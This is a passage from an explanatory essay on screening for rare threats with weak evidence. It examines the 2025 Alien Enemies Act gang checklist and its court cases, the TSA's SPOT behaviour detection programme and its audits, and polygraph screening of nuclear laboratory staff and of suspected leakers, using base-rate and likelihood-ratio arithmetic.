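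CBS News, in a broader check, found no criminal record in the United States or abroad for about three quarters of the 238 men. Most of the records it found were for non-violent offences such as theft, although about a dozen men faced accusations of murder, rape, assault or kidnapping. A man with no criminal record may still belong to a gang, and the search covered all 238 men, including those whom the government had not removed under the Act. But the findings suggest that officers had often relied on something other than convictions.

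Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, defended the checklist by saying that officials used "a litany of criteria" to make sure the men qualified for removal, as Aspen Public Radio (2025) reported. More criteria help only if each adds something the others do not. In a court declaration, the immigration official Robert Cerna argued that many of the men had no US criminal record because they had been in the country only a short time. This is a fair reason to treat a clean US record as weak evidence of innocence. But Cerna also argued that the lack of specific information about the men highlighted the risk they posed. If a criminal record raises the odds that someone is a gang member, the absence of one must lower those odds, at least slightly.

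### The courts

The legal disputes have mostly concerned the president's power to use the Act and the right of the accused to a hearing. On the day of the flights, James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, issued orders to stop the removals and told the government to turn the planes around. The planes flew on to El Salvador, but the administration denies that it violated his orders.

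In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by five votes to four. It held that detainees had to challenge their removal by filing habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to decide whether a detention is lawful, in the district where they were held. But it also required that they receive notice in time to do so. This removed a central feature of the Justice Department's guidance, under which nobody could challenge an officer's decision. Later that month the court blocked a further group of removals from northern Texas.

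In September 2025 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the proclamation was unlawful because the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or "predatory incursion". The full court set that decision aside, reheard the case, and dismissed the appeal on 13 August 2026. The government had meanwhile removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, so Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod concluded in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026) that the court could no longer give them any relief. Judge James Ho agreed but would also have upheld the president's actions, because he believed judges must defer to a president who declares an invasion.

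The law professor Steve Vladeck regards the outcome as a defeat for the government in practice. In *The End of the Alien Enemies*, he writes that there is no public sign that anyone has been removed under the Act since 15 March 2025. He also warns that, without a binding ruling, this administration or a later one is free to try again. The case did not test the checklist either. The Supreme Court had asked the Fifth Circuit whether removals under the proclamation were legal and what notice detainees should receive, and neither question required the judges to decide whether eight points identify a gang member.

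Two disputes about the original flights were before the appeals court in Washington in the autumn of 2026. In one, the full court heard arguments on 29 September about Boasberg's investigation into whether officials had committed contempt by ignoring his order. A panel had told him in April to end the investigation, but many of the judges seemed sceptical of the government's case, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026).

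The other dispute is over what the United States owes the men it removed, who have since left the Salvadoran prison for Venezuela. In February 2026 Boasberg ordered the government to arrange and pay for some of them to return so that they could contest their removal. The Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026) describes the 25 September hearing of the government's appeal. Judge Raymond Randolph suggested that release from prison was all the men could ask for, while their lawyer, Lee Gelernt of the ACLU, argued that they should be able to come back. The judges at both hearings gave no indication of when they would rule.

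## Watching for nervous travellers at US airports

US airports used a checklist similar to the gang checklist of 2025 years earlier. From 2007 to 2017, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, employed officers to watch for signs of stress, fear or deception and give points for them. The programme was called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). After the attacks of September 2001, nobody doubted that terrorists wanted to attack aircraft, but attackers were so rare that TSA had almost no way to check whether they showed these signs.

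### How officers scored passengers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the procedure in *Aviation Security* (2013). Behaviour detection officers worked in pairs and spent less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. They added up points for behaviour that was unusual for that checkpoint. If a passenger's score reached a threshold, they took him and any companions aside for a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which lasted 13 minutes on average. If the score then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something like a false passport, they called the police.

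The TSA kept its 92-item scoring form secret until a source gave a copy to The Intercept, an American news site, in 2015. The Independent's *Leaked US security documents reveal how to spot a terrorist* lists 38 of the items. Each sign of stress scored one point, each sign of fear two, and each sign of deception three. Passengers with up to three points could continue. Four or five points led to extra screening, and for six or more, officers also had to notify the police.

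Clock watching was part of a one-point item, along with fidgeting, turning the head, shuffling the feet and shaking a leg. Nobody could get extra screening just for looking at a watch, so SPOT was far more cautious than the watch rule. But related signs added up, as they did on the gang checklist. A passenger who was late for his flight could get one point each for arriving late, checking the time, sweating and panting. If he then hesitated at the checkpoint entrance, he got two more points and the officers had to tell the police. The form also gave points for opposite behaviours, such as avoiding eye contact and staring coldly, or fidgeting and standing rigidly.

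The form was better than the gang checklist in one respect, because it made some allowance for the starting odds. Officers deducted two points from an apparently married couple if both were over 55, and one point from a woman over 55 or a man over 65. They made no deduction for how rare attackers were among all other travellers.

### Referrals and arrests

TSA spent about $900 million on SPOT between 2007 and 2012. By 2012, it had about 3,000 SPOT officers at 176 airports. About 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at those airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. GAO examined the records of 49 airports that TSA considered likely targets.

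| Stage, at 49 airports over two years | Passengers | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Officers referred them for extra screening | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers then called the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police arrested them | 365 | 0.6% |

The database listed six reasons for arrest: false documents, illegal presence in the country, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". TSA officials said air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but the officials could not document that number. They produced three reports, all about passengers carrying $7,000 to $10,000 in cash whom the police had allowed to fly. The other agencies rarely told TSA how their investigations ended.

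The 49 airports handled roughly 68% of the passengers, so officers referred about one passenger in 14,000. The burden on innocent people was light. At 13 minutes each, 61,000 referrals took about 13,000 hours of passengers' time over two years, while the police in the invented town would take 500 hours of residents' time in a single hour of questioning. The expense was a bigger drawback. If the 49 airports accounted for three quarters of the spending, the same as their share of referrals, TSA spent about $800,000 per arrest.

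The low referral rate also limited what SPOT could achieve. An attacker who behaved like everyone else had a one in 14,000 chance of being referred. SPOT would have an even chance of picking out an attacker only if it referred attackers at about 7,000 times the average rate for passengers.

The officers also differed greatly in how they used the form. Officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers had no part in any referral in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than experience, age or any other trait GAO examined. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between airports. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently, which would make a passenger's score depend partly on the officer.

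A former SPOT manager told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several of the behaviours on the form. If so, officers who referred one passenger in 14,000 must have been choosing mostly by something other than the points. Vague signs leave room for prejudice, and five of the 25 officers said that colleagues at their airports picked people by race, national origin or appearance. The other 20 had not seen this. Government inspectors who investigated complaints at Boston's airport found no sign that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". The SPOT database did not record race, so nobody could use it to determine whether officers were racially profiling passengers.

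### Reading fear and deception

SPOT was based on the assumption that people who mean harm look different and that officers can see the difference. GAO checked this against four meta-analyses, which pooled the results of more than 400 studies from 60 years. On average, people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Police officers and others with relevant training did no better than anyone else. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly linked to lying, and according to one of GAO's sources, people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, contrary to popular belief.

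Someone who judges 54% of lies and 54% of truths correctly will suspect 54% of liars and 46% of honest people. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, lower than the ratio of 3 for watch checking in the town. A stricter cut-off, like the one SPOT officers used, may raise the ratio, but 1.2 is far below the 7,000 needed.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, replied that most of this research concerned trivial lies in laboratories, whereas the stakes are far higher for someone on a suicide mission. GAO answered that some of the studies did involve high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department also argued that SPOT officers were looking for fear and stress rather than lies. It cited a 2008 report by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, which found that the evidence linking behaviour to mental states was strongest for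 simple emotions. But the report also found weak evidence for deception and none for states as complex as terrorist intent. Fear may be easier to see than deceit, but many people at airports are afraid of flying, of missing a connection or of the officers.

In response to the audit, TSA shortened its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of those sources provided valid evidence, and they covered only eight of the 36 signs. Of the other 175 sources, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. The remaining 28 signs may still have some value, but TSA had no sound research to show it.

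### The 2011 validation study

The main evidence in SPOT's favour came from a study that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned and published in April 2011. It had the comparison group that the statistics on Casio watches lacked. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers chosen with SPOT and 71,589 chosen at random. A passenger counted as high-risk if he had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested him. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes was measured. A department official told Congress that the advantage was ninefold.

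GAO objected most strongly to the use of arrests. The police could arrest only passengers they met, and screening officers called the police when a passenger's score passed the second threshold. On the leaked form, a passenger SPOT had picked out already had at least four of the six points needed, while a passenger chosen at random might have none.

Suppose, for example, that each group contains 1,000 passengers, that 20 in each group are wanted by the police, and that the SPOT signs have nothing to do with being wanted. If the police check 140 passengers from the SPOT group and ten from the random group, they will find, on average, 2.8 wanted people in the first and 0.2 in the second. SPOT will appear to be 14 times as good as chance only because the police checked 14 times as many passengers from its group.

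The arrests fit this explanation. Everyone the police arrested from the random group had false documents or a prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested from the SPOT group had neither. The reasons for their arrests included outstanding warrants, drunkenness, disorderly conduct and suspected illegal entry. With arrests left out, SPOT was only slightly more likely than random selection to find passengers with false documents or prohibited or illegal items.

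The study had other problems. The officers knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. Local managers decided whether their airports took part. Officers screened 61% of the random group but only 33% of the SPOT group between July and September 2010, so seasonal differences among travellers could have affected the result. At one airport, officers chose "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. Some airports left certain kinds of passengers, probably lower-risk ones, out of the random group, which would have made SPOT look worse than it was.

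In a second part of the study, the contractor used records of 247,630 SPOT referrals to test 41 signs one at a time and found that 14 were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the records at once, 18 signs were more common among high-risk passengers for at least one outcome, but 20 were less common among them for at least one outcome. The department said GAO's statistical method had introduced errors, and GAO considered the records too unreliable for firm conclusions.

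The 20 negative results are also weaker evidence against SPOT than they seem, because the records covered only people whom officers had already referred. A disguise was worth three points, so someone in disguise needed only one more point for a referral, while someone who trembled needed three more. If people in disguise often carry false passports, trembling would be less common among referred passengers with false passports than among other referred passengers, even if the two were unrelated among passengers in general.

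### False passports and terrorists

Even without flaws, the study would have shown only that SPOT finds people with false documents, drugs or warrants. In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, criticised studies of this kind for treating success at catching drug smugglers and wanted people as if it were success at catching terrorists.

Suppose 30% of people with false passports sweat heavily at a checkpoint, compared with 3% of other passengers. Heavy sweating then has a likelihood ratio of 10 as a sign of a false passport. Its ratio as a sign of an attacker is the share of attackers who sweat heavily divided by about 3%, but that share cannot be worked out from the passport figures. If it is 30%, the ratio is again 10, but if attackers are no more likely to sweat heavily than anyone else, the ratio is 1 and the sign is useless.

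SPOT's defenders could plausibly argue that smugglers and attackers are both hiding something and fear discovery, but this is an assumption. An attacker may have a genuine passport and nothing unusual in his bag until late in the plot, or he may have rehearsed the journey until it no longer frightened him. In its November 2012 plan for measuring SPOT, TSA included the link between these outcomes and actual terrorists as something to study. It described this measure as qualitative and did not expect precise results.

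### The case for keeping SPOT

TSA defended SPOT as one part of a "layered approach to deter, detect and disrupt" attackers. A layer that usually fails can still be worth having if it sometimes stops people the others miss. Behaviour detection might do this, since it does not depend on recognising a particular weapon and could work when an X-ray machine fails. But its value depends on how many more attackers it stops. If the other layers miss one attacker in five, and SPOT refers one in 14,000 of those, the share who get through falls from 20% to about 19.999%. TSA had not compared SPOT with other kinds of screening, so it did not know whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

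The scale of a possible attack gives the defenders a better argument. TSA officials calculated the return on SPOT by assuming one attack a year on the scale of September 2001, causing $50 billion in losses. SPOT cost about $200 million a year, so on that assumption it needed to stop only one such attack in 250 to pay for itself. GAO objected that TSA had not justified the frequency or explained why it considered only catastrophic attacks. The table shows how much the result depends on the frequency, assuming that a referral always stops the attacker.

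| Attacks that would succeed without SPOT | Share SPOT must stop to break even | How many times as likely as the average passenger attackers must be to get a referral |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.4% | 56 |
| One in 10 years | 4% | 560 |
| One in 25 years | 10% | 1,400 |
| One in 100 years | 40% | 5,600 |

The 2011 study measured the same kind of advantage for high-risk passengers, so its figures can be compared directly with the last column. Even the study's highest figure, 52, falls slightly short of what SPOT would need if a catastrophic attack were due every year. The calculation leaves out smaller attacks, the value of ordinary arrests and any attacks that SPOT deterred, all of which would help SPOT's case.

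Deterrence is hard to assess because people who give up a plot seldom tell the authorities. In another report, *Aviation Security* (September 2017), GAO reviewed six of TSA's security measures and found that TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its measures, although GAO and the White House budget office had both suggested ways to estimate it. SPOT may have deterred someone, but officers who chose passengers at random would also have made it risky to carry a bomb through an airport. Deterrence is therefore a reason to have officers and searches, not to use the checklist. The checklist would deter more attackers only if they believed it worked, and a published audit gave them reason to doubt that it did.

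Defenders of the program can also say, correctly, that there are too few real attackers for any method to pass the test SPOT's critics want. To get partly around this, TSA's 2012 plan proposed sending actors through checkpoints with tasks stressful enough to imitate an attacker's state of mind. If officers missed all of 100 actors, TSA could be about 95% confident that they would catch fewer than 3% of such people. To rule out even the 0.4% catch rate in the first row of the table, they would have to miss about 750 actors in a row. An actor knows that he will go home afterwards, so success with actors would prove little about attackers, but repeated failure would be a bad sign. The plan also proposed showing several officers the same video of passengers to see whether their scores agreed, which requires no attackers. When TSA drew up the plan, it had no data from either test.

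### How often to check each person

Even if a sign has some value, it is not obvious how much more often officers should check the people who show it. William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas, showed in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009) that checking people in proportion to the chance that they are attackers can be no better than choosing them at random. Under this intuitive rule, someone who is 100 times as likely to be an attacker gets 100 times as many checks.

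Press considered officers who look for one attacker in a population, always recognise him when they check him, and keep no record of whom they have already cleared. Let p be the chance that a particular person is the attacker, and q the chance that any given check falls on that person. If that person is the attacker, the officers need an average of 1 ÷ q checks to reach him. The overall average is therefore the sum of p ÷ q over everyone. If q equals p, each person adds 1 to the sum, so the total is the number of people in the population, the same as when everyone is equally likely to be checked. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p.

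Suppose there are 101 regular travellers. One of them, Adam, has a 50% chance of being the attacker, and each of the other 100 has a 0.5% chance.

| Method | Share of checks that fall on Adam | Average number of checks to find the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 1% | 101 |
| In proportion to the chance of guilt | 50% | 101 |
| In proportion to its square root | 9% | 60.5 |

Proportional checking finds Adam quickly if he is guilty, but if he is innocent, the officers waste half their checks on a man they have already cleared. Under the square-root rule, they check Adam ten times as often as each of the others, although he is 100 times as likely to be the attacker. Officers who kept records could do better by checking Adam once and then each of the others in turn, finding the attacker in about 26 checks on average.

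Under the rule, officers should select passengers almost at random when a sign is as weak as those in the deception research. If nervous passengers are 1.2 times as likely as calm ones to be attackers, officers should check them only about 1.1 times as often. Doubt about whether there is an attacker lowers everyone's probability of being one, p, by the same factor, so it affects whether to check people but not how to divide the checks among them.

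The rule suits an attacker who passes through the system many times. If an attacker will take only one flight and officers can make a fixed number of checks, they are most likely to catch him by checking the passengers who are most likely to be attackers. That works only if attackers cannot learn which passengers the officers ignore.

### Missing what is rarely there

These calculations treat the officers' skill as fixed, but experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In one experiment cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from about 7% to 30%. Trained security officers and radiologists show the effect too. In real baggage checks and cancer screening, targets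 appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

This happens partly because searchers adapt to finding nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people who rarely saw a target looked at fewer objects before moving on and became less willing to report a target. As a result, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more targets. *You shall not pass* reports a similar pattern in identity checks. When only 20% of the photographs failed to match the person, participants made more mistakes on those, and the same happened with matching photographs when only 20% matched.

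None of these experiments involved watching people in a queue, so the size of the effect on SPOT is unknown. But conditions at the checkpoints were similar, since an average officer made fewer than two referrals in four weeks of work and called the police about once every 20 weeks. The effect works in the opposite direction to base-rate neglect, because an officer who has watched thousands of harmless passengers may stop expecting an attacker at all. A low base rate can therefore make most suspicions false and also make officers more likely to miss a real threat.

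The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that were tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs, as SPOT officers did. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. In that one, the experimenters mixed in short periods when targets were common and told participants whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Supervisors can give baggage screeners similar practice by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. To give SPOT officers such practice, they would have needed a steady supply of convincing actors.

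### The end of the programme

In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence that the signs could identify dangerous passengers. TSA submitted a report that August, with a revised set of signs and plans for further tests. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA closed the programme in fiscal year 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million into ordinary passenger screening. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts in officer numbers.

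By 2026 SPOT had been closed for about nine years, but the practice may have continued. Its former officers went to work at the same checkpoints, and in 2017 TSA still had its revised list of 36 signs.

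## Polygraph tests for spies among laboratory staff

In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began giving laboratory staff polygraph tests to find spies. Airport officers had judged by eye whether a passenger was afraid, but the department used an instrument. Foreign governments do try to recruit laboratory staff, so the threat was real, but very few of the staff could have been spies.

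### The Wen Ho Lee case

Critics had complained about security at the laboratories for years. In 1998 US officials found evidence that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and they suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. The Department of Energy started polygraph screening in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Congress told it that autumn to cover 13,000 and expanded the programme again in 2000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said testing 800 would be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces these changes.

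The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes three polygraph tests that Lee himself had taken by then. In 1984 the FBI decided that he had passed and closed its case. In December 1998 an examiner working for the department concluded that he was truthful when he denied espionage. A month later, the department's supervisors reviewed the charts and could not confirm that opinion, and the FBI's polygraph unit concluded that he had not passed. In February 1999 an FBI examiner judged him deceptive on two questions and reached no conclusion on two others.

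Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information, and he pleaded guilty to one. It is unclear from that outcome which examiners were right, but in 1998 the experts disagreed about the same charts. Lee's case led Congress to require polygraph screening.

### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. If questions about spying produce stronger reactions than other questions, the examiner infers that the person is lying.

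The polygraph detects the body's response to a perceived threat, according to Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 of these tests. He says in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that it "does not detect lies". Liars may feel threatened by a question about spying, but so may honest people who fear the examiner won't believe them. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others already think they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

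Polygraph screening is harder than using a polygraph to investigate a crime, because the examiner has no specific event to ask about. A detective can ask a suspect whether he took a particular file home yesterday. An examiner screening staff asks whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. A scientist who once said slightly too much at a conference may not know the true answer. If she says no and worries about it, she may react as strongly as a spy.

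The council reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In these studies, the tests separated lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. The council thought the tests were almost certainly less accurate in screening.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council calculated what would happen if a laboratory tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it expected of any real polygraph. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen spy reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen innocent employee, so a perfect test scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

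| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Innocent employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive cut-off, a fairly weak reaction counts as a fail. The test catches eight of the ten spies, but only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the strict cut-off, only a very strong reaction counts. About one in 20 of those who fail is then a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs and access to secrets.

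The test is the same in both rows. Spies tend to react more strongly than innocent employees, but some spies are calm and some innocent people are terrified. If the department lowers the cut-off to catch the calmer spies, it also fails more innocent people, and if it raises the cut-off to protect the innocent, more spies pass. Only a more accurate test can reduce both false positives and false negatives.

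The trade-off between catching spies and failing innocent employees gets worse towards either extreme. The council's simplest model treats the reactions of spies and innocent employees as two bell curves of the same width. In it, catching 90% of spies means failing about 3,000 innocent employees, and catching 99% means failing about 7,000. The department could instead require such a strong reaction for a fail that a person who failed was as likely as not to be a spy. But it would then catch only one spy in 250, so with ten spies at the laboratory it would have about a 4% chance of catching any of them.

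### Weaker tests and rarer spies

A strict cut-off helps even less when the test is less accurate. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people would fail for each spy caught if one employee in 1,000 were a spy.

| Accuracy index | Catching 80% of spies | Catching 50% | Catching 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 208 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 452 | 232 | 104 |
| 0.70 | 634 | 411 | 240 |
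| 0.60 | 741 | 545 | 370 |

With an index of 0.90, moving from the sensitive cut-off to the strict one cuts the number of innocent people flagged per spy caught to about a tenth. With an index of 0.60, the same move only halves that number, although the department misses just as many more spies. At 0.60, very strong reactions are almost as common among innocent employees as among spies, and there are 999 innocent employees for each spy.

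The base rate matters more than the cut-off or the accuracy. Consider a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 that catches half of the guilty. If police give it to a group of suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If a laboratory gives it to staff, one in 1,000 of whom is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are spies. A detective can therefore get good results from the polygraph even if it is useless for screening.

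The assumed rate of ten spies in 10,000 people may also be too high. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if there had been ten spies among those agents, a test with the sensitive cut-off would have failed about 2,000 innocent agents for each spy it caught.

Supporters can reply that a stolen weapon design might do thousands of times as much harm as investigating an innocent scientist, which would lower the action threshold enough to justify investigating everyone who fails. But if each case takes an investigator a month, the 1,606 people who fail at the sensitive cut-off would require about 134 years of one investigator's work. Doctors can follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found that no such second test existed for spies. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved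 polygraph cases, and some of its officers were effectively suspended for years.

### The spies who passed

Agencies mostly avoided this problem by failing very few people. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, 290 people, or about 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something relevant. After the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying, it tested about 700 staff, and less than 1% had unresolved results. Rates this low spare innocent people, but they suggest that the agencies used cut-offs most spies would pass. The council thought Hanssen would probably have escaped detection even if he had taken three tests during his 15 years of spying.

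Other spies did take the test and pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed while spying for Moscow and went on working. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). In a letter from prison, Ames (2000) called the polygraph "junk science". Salon (1999) reports that Larry Wu-Tai Chin, an intelligence analyst who worked for China until his arrest in 1985, also passed.

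Such cases show that spies can pass a polygraph test, but not how often they do. A spy who fails the test when he applies for a job never becomes a well-known case, and agencies may keep quiet about those they catch with a polygraph. A CIA examiner who had worked with Ames complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Rejoinder on Polygraph* that the council had not addressed whether polygraph tests had caught any spies. His objection is fair, but the council's conclusion does not depend on the answer, because its table already assumes a test that catches eight spies in ten.

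Relying on a passed polygraph test may be more dangerous than distrusting a failed one. In the council's example, an employee's chance of being a spy is one in 1,000 before the test and still one in 1,245 after passing it at the strict cut-off. Yet the council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed a person who passed was "cleared". Managers who believe this may watch a spy less closely because he has passed.

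The table probably overstates the test's accuracy here too, since it doesn't account for spies who train to beat it. People can deliberately alter everything a polygraph measures, for example by tensing muscles or concentrating on something frightening during the comparison questions. Professional spies have more reason to learn such methods than anyone else, and foreign governments can teach them.

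### Confessions and deterrence

The admissions that polygraph screening prompts are a better argument for it than its accuracy. Mauriello says that more people have confessed to him before he attached the sensors than afterwards. An admission can be much stronger evidence than a reaction on a chart, because investigators can check its details. Sullivan (2017), in *CIA and the Polygraph*, cites figures showing that the CIA rejected 8% of the applicants who took the test, 92% of them as a direct result of information that came out during it.

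These figures show that the test produces information, but not how many of the rejected applicants were dangerous. Someone may admit to taking drugs or exaggerating on a form without having any interest in espionage. Spies have the most to lose by confessing, so they may be the least likely to do it.

Screening may also discourage spies from applying and employees from becoming spies. The council thought this likely, but it found very little research on what makes a polygraph deter people. As with the airport checklist, deterrence depends on whether people believe the test works. The tests can drive away loyal scientists who fear failing them.

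The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, disputes the claim that accuracy is low. It cites accuracy rates of 80% to 98% in studies, mostly of tests about specific incidents, and sees no reason to expect much lower rates in screening. But even if a test judged 98% of spies and 98% of innocent employees correctly, about 200 innocent people among the council's 10,000 employees would fail along with the ten spies. At that accuracy, a sensitive test would be about as precise as the strict one in the table, but the department would still have 20 innocent suspects for each spy.

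### What the department did next

The council concluded that screening forced the department to choose between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It advised federal agencies not to rely on polygraph tests to screen staff. If agencies used the tests anyway, the council said, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to dismissal.

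In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham decided to keep the programme. He argued that it already fitted the council's advice, because the department used the tests only to trigger further inquiry. Senators from both parties criticised him, and that September his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, proposed cutting the number of people subject to testing from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

The final rule, issued in October 2006, ended routine screening without a specific cause. Causes included signs of secret contact with a foreign power, or an assignment to another agency that required the test. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. It kept some random tests for deterrence, and its guidelines barred officials from denying anyone access because of a polygraph result alone.

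Requiring a cause for a test can make a fail more informative because it raises the base rate of spies among the people tested. If one in 100 of the people with suspicious foreign contacts were a spy, instead of one in 1,000, a test with an index of 0.90 would fail 21 innocent people for each spy at the sensitive cut-off, rather than 208. The random tests do not raise the base rate. If the department had simply tested every tenth employee, it would have had fewer innocent suspects but also fewer chances to find a spy, and a fail would have been no more informative.

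### The search for leakers

Polygraph testing has since spread to the search for leakers. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees to find out who had talked to the press. The Department of Homeland Security said that it "can, should, and will polygraph personnel". In October, ClearanceJobs (2025) described reports that the Pentagon might test more of its officials over leaks, including leaks of sensitive but unclassified information.

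By September 2026 investigators had polygraphed about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon gives polygraphs to Joint Staff officials in attempt to find leak*, which cites the New York Times. The Joint Staff has 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026). Investigators asked the officials whether they had given journalists classified information, including details of dwindling weapons stocks. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the highest-ranking people in the military took the tests.

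Such an investigation has an advantage over screening a laboratory because examiners can ask about a particular disclosure and the base rate may be much higher. Suppose one of the 50 officials was the leaker and the test had an index of 0.90. At the sensitive cut-off, the leaker would have an 80% chance of failing, and about eight innocent officials would fail too. Anyone who failed would have about a 9% chance of being the leaker, which is far above the 0.5% in the laboratory but still a poor basis for ending a career. If there was only an even chance that the leaker was among the 50, that chance would fall to about 5%.

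A former CIA officer writing in Defense One (2025) is harsher, saying that the council and later reviews in 2004 and 2019 all found the polygraph to be more theatre than fact. That overstates the council's finding, since it judged that tests about specific incidents performed well above chance. A test about a known leak could therefore have some value if investigators treat the result as a lead. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the tests can appear to offer more certainty than they do.

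### When suspicion inside an organisation makes sense

The argument so far assumes that an organisation can wait for better evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, explains why waiting may fail in his November 2025 essay *Paranoia*. A buyer who worries about defective used cars can pay for an inspection, but the inspection is worthless if a dishonest dealer owns the inspection company. Similarly, a capable spy can learn how his employer checks for spies and feed his employer reassuring information, so leaders who insist on proof may be relying on evidence that the spy controls.

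Habryka thinks leaders in this position may reasonably get rid of people they cannot trust, even though the purge looks insane from outside and catches many innocent people. A new chief executive, for example, may be right to dismiss nearly everyone who has absorbed a culture of deceit. The burden can also be lighter than under the watch rule, because nobody has a right to handle nuclear secrets and an employer can sometimes move a suspect to other work instead of punishing him.

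His main historical example is Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union. Many people in America and Europe believed they were innocent. In 1995 the US government released decoded Soviet messages that confirmed Julius's part in a spy ring. The case shows that a suspicion can look paranoid to the public and still be correct. The case supports a purge less well, because the prosecution relied on testimony from the couple's collaborators, and the decoded messages concerned particular people. Neither came from screening a whole workforce for disloyalty.

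The council's figures can show when a purge would work. Suppose two organisations of 10,000 members each dismiss everyone who fails the test at the sensitive cut-off. One is the laboratory with ten spies, and the other has 5,000 members working against its leadership.

| | Laboratory | Half-hostile organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile members dismissed | 8 of 10 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| Loyal members dismissed | 1,598 of 9,990 | about 800 of 5,000 |
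| Hostile share before the purge | 0.1% | 50% |
| Hostile share after the purge | 0.02% | 19% |

The leaders of the half-hostile organisation dismiss five enemies for each loyal member and might well have no better option, whereas the laboratory dismisses 200 loyal employees for each spy. Habryka's argument is therefore strongest for an organisation that is, in his words, "surrounded by lots of spies". But leaders who feel surrounded may be wrong, and he acknowledges that hunting for spies makes people more paranoid and less responsive to evidence, which leads to further purges.

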